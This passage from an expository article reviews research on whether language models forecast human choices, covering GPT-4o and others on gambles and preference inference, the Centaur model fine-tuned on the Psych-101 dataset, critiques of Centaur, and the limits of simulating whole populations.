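| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. Reasoning brought the forecasts somewhat closer to people's choices but much closer to expected value. Based on the published errors, GPT-4o after reasoning predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97 per cent of the problems, but most people chose it in only about 74 per cent.

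Reasoning also made the forecasts too confident. Llama-3-70B's forecasts correlated better with people's choices, but their mean squared error rose from 0.114 to 0.163 because the model gave all-or-nothing answers to problems on which people were divided. Next-token training penalises such overconfidence heavily. If 70 per cent of people choose a gamble, a forecast of 70 per cent has an average loss of 0.88 bits per choice, while a forecast of 99 per cent has a loss of 2.0 bits. The experiment therefore measures the forecasts a model makes after reasoning in writing, which can differ from the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

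The prompt may have pushed the models towards expected value, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". It also included a bonus rule, under which people would get a tenth of their winnings, and nothing if they lost. This rule makes expected value a poor standard for some gambles. An even chance of winning or losing $20 has an expected value of zero but an average bonus of $1, while a certain $5 pays a bonus of only 50 cents. Taking the gamble is therefore sensible, although the comparison counts that choice as a departure from rational choice.

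Still, the wording can't explain everything. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to forecast the same choices for men and women of different ages, and then for a monkey. The forecasts for the monkey correlated more strongly with real human choices (0.63) than the forecasts for people did (0.53 to 0.55). GPT-4o could evidently forecast less rational choices but didn't do so when asked about people.

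### Inferring what someone likes

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem of inferring what people like from what they choose. They used an experiment in which people had ranked 47 choices between bags of coloured candy by how strongly each suggested a liking for one colour. Someone who takes a single black candy over a bag of four other colours probably likes black a lot, but taking the only bag on offer reveals nothing. In another version, the items were electric shocks, and choosing one shock over several is only weak evidence of a person's tastes.

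After reasoning, GPT-4o ranked the candy choices much as people did (a correlation of 0.97) and much as a rational model did (0.95). Like inverse planning, that model assumes people usually choose what they value most. For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.87 with people's, but at only 0.68 and 0.74 with those of the two main rational models. So GPT-4o judged other people's preferences much as people do, including where people depart from the rational models.

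A model can be good at this and bad at forecasting gambles because people also assume that others are more rational than they really are. Text records people's explanations of actions as well as the actions themselves, and those explanations usually give reasons that make the actions look carefully thought out. Liu and colleagues add that editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and news articles. A model that learns from such text could learn how people think about each other, including the errors they make.

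This account is plausible but not yet established. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to forecast the same gambles, so it is unknown whether people would have made the same errors as the models. They do cite an earlier finding that is consistent with it, that people expect others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they are themselves. Developers had also post-trained all five models. Liu and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings teaches a model what raters expect of people, while training on human-written answers brings it closer to how people behave. If so, some of the models' excess rationality may come from post-training.

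Someone who underestimates how often people make mistakes will infer the wrong goals, because they will read a slip as a preference. They would conclude, for example, that the woman who meant to go to the gym but stayed at home preferred to stay at home.

### Choosing well and forecasting well

Many studies measure how rational language models' own decisions are. The results don't show how well the models predict people's decisions. A good forecaster can identify the best choice and still predict that someone else will miss it, as Maia-2 does with beginners at chess.

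The models in Liu and colleagues' study seem not to have distinguished between predicting what other people would choose and choosing for themselves. When GPT-4o chose gambles for itself after reasoning, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as its forecasts for other people. It may have made those forecasts by working out the better gamble, as if everyone else would do the same.

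Older models also made mistakes, but most were unlike people's. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve puzzles that people often get wrong in known ways, and ran each puzzle ten times. GPT-4 gave a correct answer with sound reasoning 69 per cent of the time and made the typical human error 4 per cent of the time. The smallest Llama 2 model was wrong 78 per cent of the time, but only 17 per cent of its answers showed the human error. The same model often gave different answers to the same puzzle.

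Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern across several families of models. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs the most advanced models often answered rationally. Telling a model to decide rationally reduced its biases. This is useful for anyone who wants good decisions from a model, but a less biased model won't necessarily be better at predicting biased people.

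### Centaur

A model might predict people's choices better if it learned from records of them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. The experiments include gambles, slot machines with unknown payouts, memory tests and games that require planning two steps ahead. Each text contains the instructions, followed by everything one participant saw and did, in order.

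Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a base model with 70 billion weights, on these texts and called the result Centaur. The training used the usual cross-entropy loss, but counted it only on the tokens that recorded a participant's response. The original weights stayed fixed. If $X$ is the input to a layer and $W$ its original weights, the new output is

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2,$$

where training adjusts only the two thin matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of their effect. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs has 64 million original weights, but its two new matrices have only 128,000 between them. In total, the additions came to 0.15 per cent of the model's size.

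Fine-tuning could have taught the model a lot, because 0.15 per cent of 70 billion is still about 100 million weights, four times as many as Othello-GPT has altogether. The model's performance before fine-tuning is a better guide to what it learned in pretraining. The table gives the average loss per response in natural-log units, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
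|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step planning game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

On familiar experiments, a model trained only to predict text predicted people's choices nearly as well as models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and that Binz and colleagues had fitted to other participants' data. Its loss of 0.58 nats per response is equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of 56 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 64 per cent for Centaur, the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning reduced the loss by about 0.2 bits per response and improved the predictions in every experiment.

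Some of Centaur's advantage over guessing was already there before fine-tuning, and the share differed between games. In the two-step game, every choice is between two options, so guessing has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Llama reduced this by 0.06 and Centaur by 0.18, so about a third of the gain came before fine-tuning. In the game with three options, where guessing has a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, the share was about 70 per cent.

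The specialised models did worst in the game with three options because Binz and colleagues had fitted them to a similar game with two. Centaur did well there and in logical reasoning, a subject Psych-101 leaves out, which suggests that its knowledge of people carries over to some new situations. A smaller version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama did well on experiments similar to its training data but generalised less reliably, so larger models may acquire something in pretraining that helps with unfamiliar experiments. Fine-tuning made no statistically clear difference in one further test, which involved a long series of linked decisions.

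Binz and colleagues also compared the original Llama with versions that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, reasoning or role-play. None of these predicted people's choices better than the base model. The usual post-training therefore doesn't explain Llama's ability to predict choices, and the gain came specifically from data on human behaviour.

One experiment came close to testing whether Centaur can predict people from their motives. The original participants predicted the moves of other players in four economic games. Some of these players were people, and others were artificial agents whose moves had matching statistics. Given the same task, Centaur predicted people correctly 64 per cent of the time and the artificial agents 35 per cent of the time. The original participants had shown the same pattern. A program that only counted moves should have done about equally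 well on both, so Centaur evidently uses information about how people play. That information could be about motives or about common strategies.

### What a participant's history gives away

Centaur and Llama have access to a participant's earlier responses when they predict each new one. Some of their success may therefore come from picking up an individual's habits, which requires no general knowledge of people. Binz and colleagues checked this in two experiments, choices13k and one about waiting for larger rewards. With the earlier responses available, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, the best score that should be possible using only the current question. Without them, it reached about half the ceiling and only matched the specialised models.

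In choices13k, this is probably because participants answered each problem five times, so the history often includes the same person's earlier answer to the same question. Without the history, Centaur still predicts choices reasonably well, but no better than a good theory of how people choose between gambles.

Other researchers have tested whether Centaur understands its tasks or exploits superficial statistical cues. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, systematically changed what Centaur was told and conclude that it is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they argue that Centaur's answers don't depend on what the questions mean.

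What stays in the prompt determines how damaging such a test is. Suppose a participant has pressed the key for the better slot machine 50 times, and an experimenter deletes the instruction to win points. A good predictor's forecasts should stay the same, because the 50 choices already show what she is trying to do. If the experimenter instead tells the model that the participant wants to lose points, the instruction contradicts her choices, and a predictor may reasonably give more weight to the choices. The cleanest test would reverse the instruction before the first response, when there is no history to rely on, and compare the forecast with what people do under the reversed instruction.

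A poor model of behaviour can also do well at predicting one choice at a time. Someone playing two slot machines might switch between them about once in 20 choices, whenever the payouts change. The rule "same as last time" would correctly predict about 95 per cent of her choices. But if the rule were used to generate a whole session, it would produce the same choice every time, whatever the payouts.

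*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a gap of this kind in reversal learning, a task where the better option changes without warning. Centaur predicted single choices better than Llama and about as well as a model built for the task, but it did not generate realistic behaviour. These choices came from a simple simulated learner, so the prediction result doesn't concern people directly. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this test, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better. When Centaur made its own choices, it kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

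Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations, with better results. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Familiarity may explain the difference, since Psych-101 includes this game but not card sorting.

Centaur also lacks some human limits. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from ours, as the University of Bristol reports in *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. According to the news report in Science (2025), Centaur recalled too many digits. A transformer has access to every digit in its prompt, so it has to learn from data that people forget them. It can learn this for the list lengths in its training data without learning that memory has a limit,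 and then mispredict how much people recall from longer lists.

### Accurate forecasts from simple rules

Some critics object more to the conclusions drawn from Centaur than to its predictions. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". They note that its developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition and moderated that claim for publication. In the published paper, the developers call a predictive model a first step and leave the unified theory to future research.

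Comparing the models with brain scans does little to settle this. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted people's brain activity in the two-step game better than Llama's did, and most accurately in the left motor cortex. But participants pressed the keys with their right hands, so, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge, the result may only reflect how well Centaur predicts which key a participant will press.

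Another of their analyses shows that accurate forecasts may need very little. People chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had recommended each one. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler rule did not, and used them to write a new formula. The probability of choosing product A is proportional to

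$$\exp\big(\beta\,[\sigma\, w_1 \cdot x_A + (1-\sigma)\, w_2 \cdot x_A]\big),$$

where $x_A$ lists A's recommendations as ones and zeros. The weights $w_1 = (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125)$ favour the most reliable experts, and $w_2 = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ simply counts recommendations. The number $\sigma$ sets the balance between the two, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the person follows the result.

Suppose the first expert recommends only A, the second and third recommend only B, and the fourth recommends both. A scores 1.125 and B scores 0.875 with the first set of weights, while A scores 2 and B scores 3 with the second, so the formula predicts A only if $\sigma$ is above 0.8. The formula fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

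In this experiment, the formula matches the accuracy of Centaur, which has 70 billion weights, without a variable for what a person wants. Everyone was trying to pick the better product, just as nearly every chess player is trying to win. Participants in most Psych-101 experiments also seem to share a goal, since the instructions state it. These experiments test whether a model can predict how people pursue a given goal, including the shortcuts they take, much more than whether it can infer an unstated one.

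### Forecasting a whole population

Researchers also use language models to stand in for study participants and to predict public opinion. These uses require a model to predict how people differ as well as what most of them would answer. If 60 per cent of voters favour a policy and a model gives each simulated voter the most probable answer, the simulated poll shows 100 per cent in favour and omits the minority view. The same effect helped networks trained on weak players' games to play better chess, because choosing the most common move removes individual mistakes.

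Liu and colleagues encountered this problem directly. In a sample of 1,000 gambles, the models gave the same answer every time once they had reasoned step by step, even at a temperature that normally produces varied answers. Describing the person as a man or a woman, or as younger or older, hardly changed GPT-4o's forecasts either. (The choices13k data don't include this information, so the experiment can't show how much real groups differ.)

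GPT-4-Turbo's mean squared error after reasoning fell from 0.160 to 0.120 when it estimated what share of people would choose each gamble instead of predicting one person's choice. Its correlation with people's choices stayed about the same, at 0.62, and its estimates still followed expected value closely, with a correlation of 0.85. The improvement therefore came mainly from less extreme forecasts, and the model still overestimated how rationally people choose.

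Groups of simulated people can also be too alike in how they interact. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model play economic games with each other. The groups were more cooperative and more homogeneous than human groups. Because the models were making their own decisions, these results show the risk of using models as participants. A model asked to describe human disagreement might still do so accurately.

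Training on individual records seems to help. In the two-step game, some people repeat whatever was rewarded, others plan with a model of how the game works, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated players covered the same range instead of clustering around the average. Centaur also predicted people's moral choices and everyday behavioural tendencies better than the original Llama, although Psych-101 contains no studies of either. Questions on these topics resemble an ordinary survey more than slot-machine games do.

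Binz and colleagues acknowledge gaps in Psych-101. It contains little information about participants' age, personality or social background, so Centaur can learn that people differ but has to infer what someone is like from their earlier responses. Most participants also come from rich, educated, Western populations, so a model that correctly captures how much they vary could still be wrong about everyone else.
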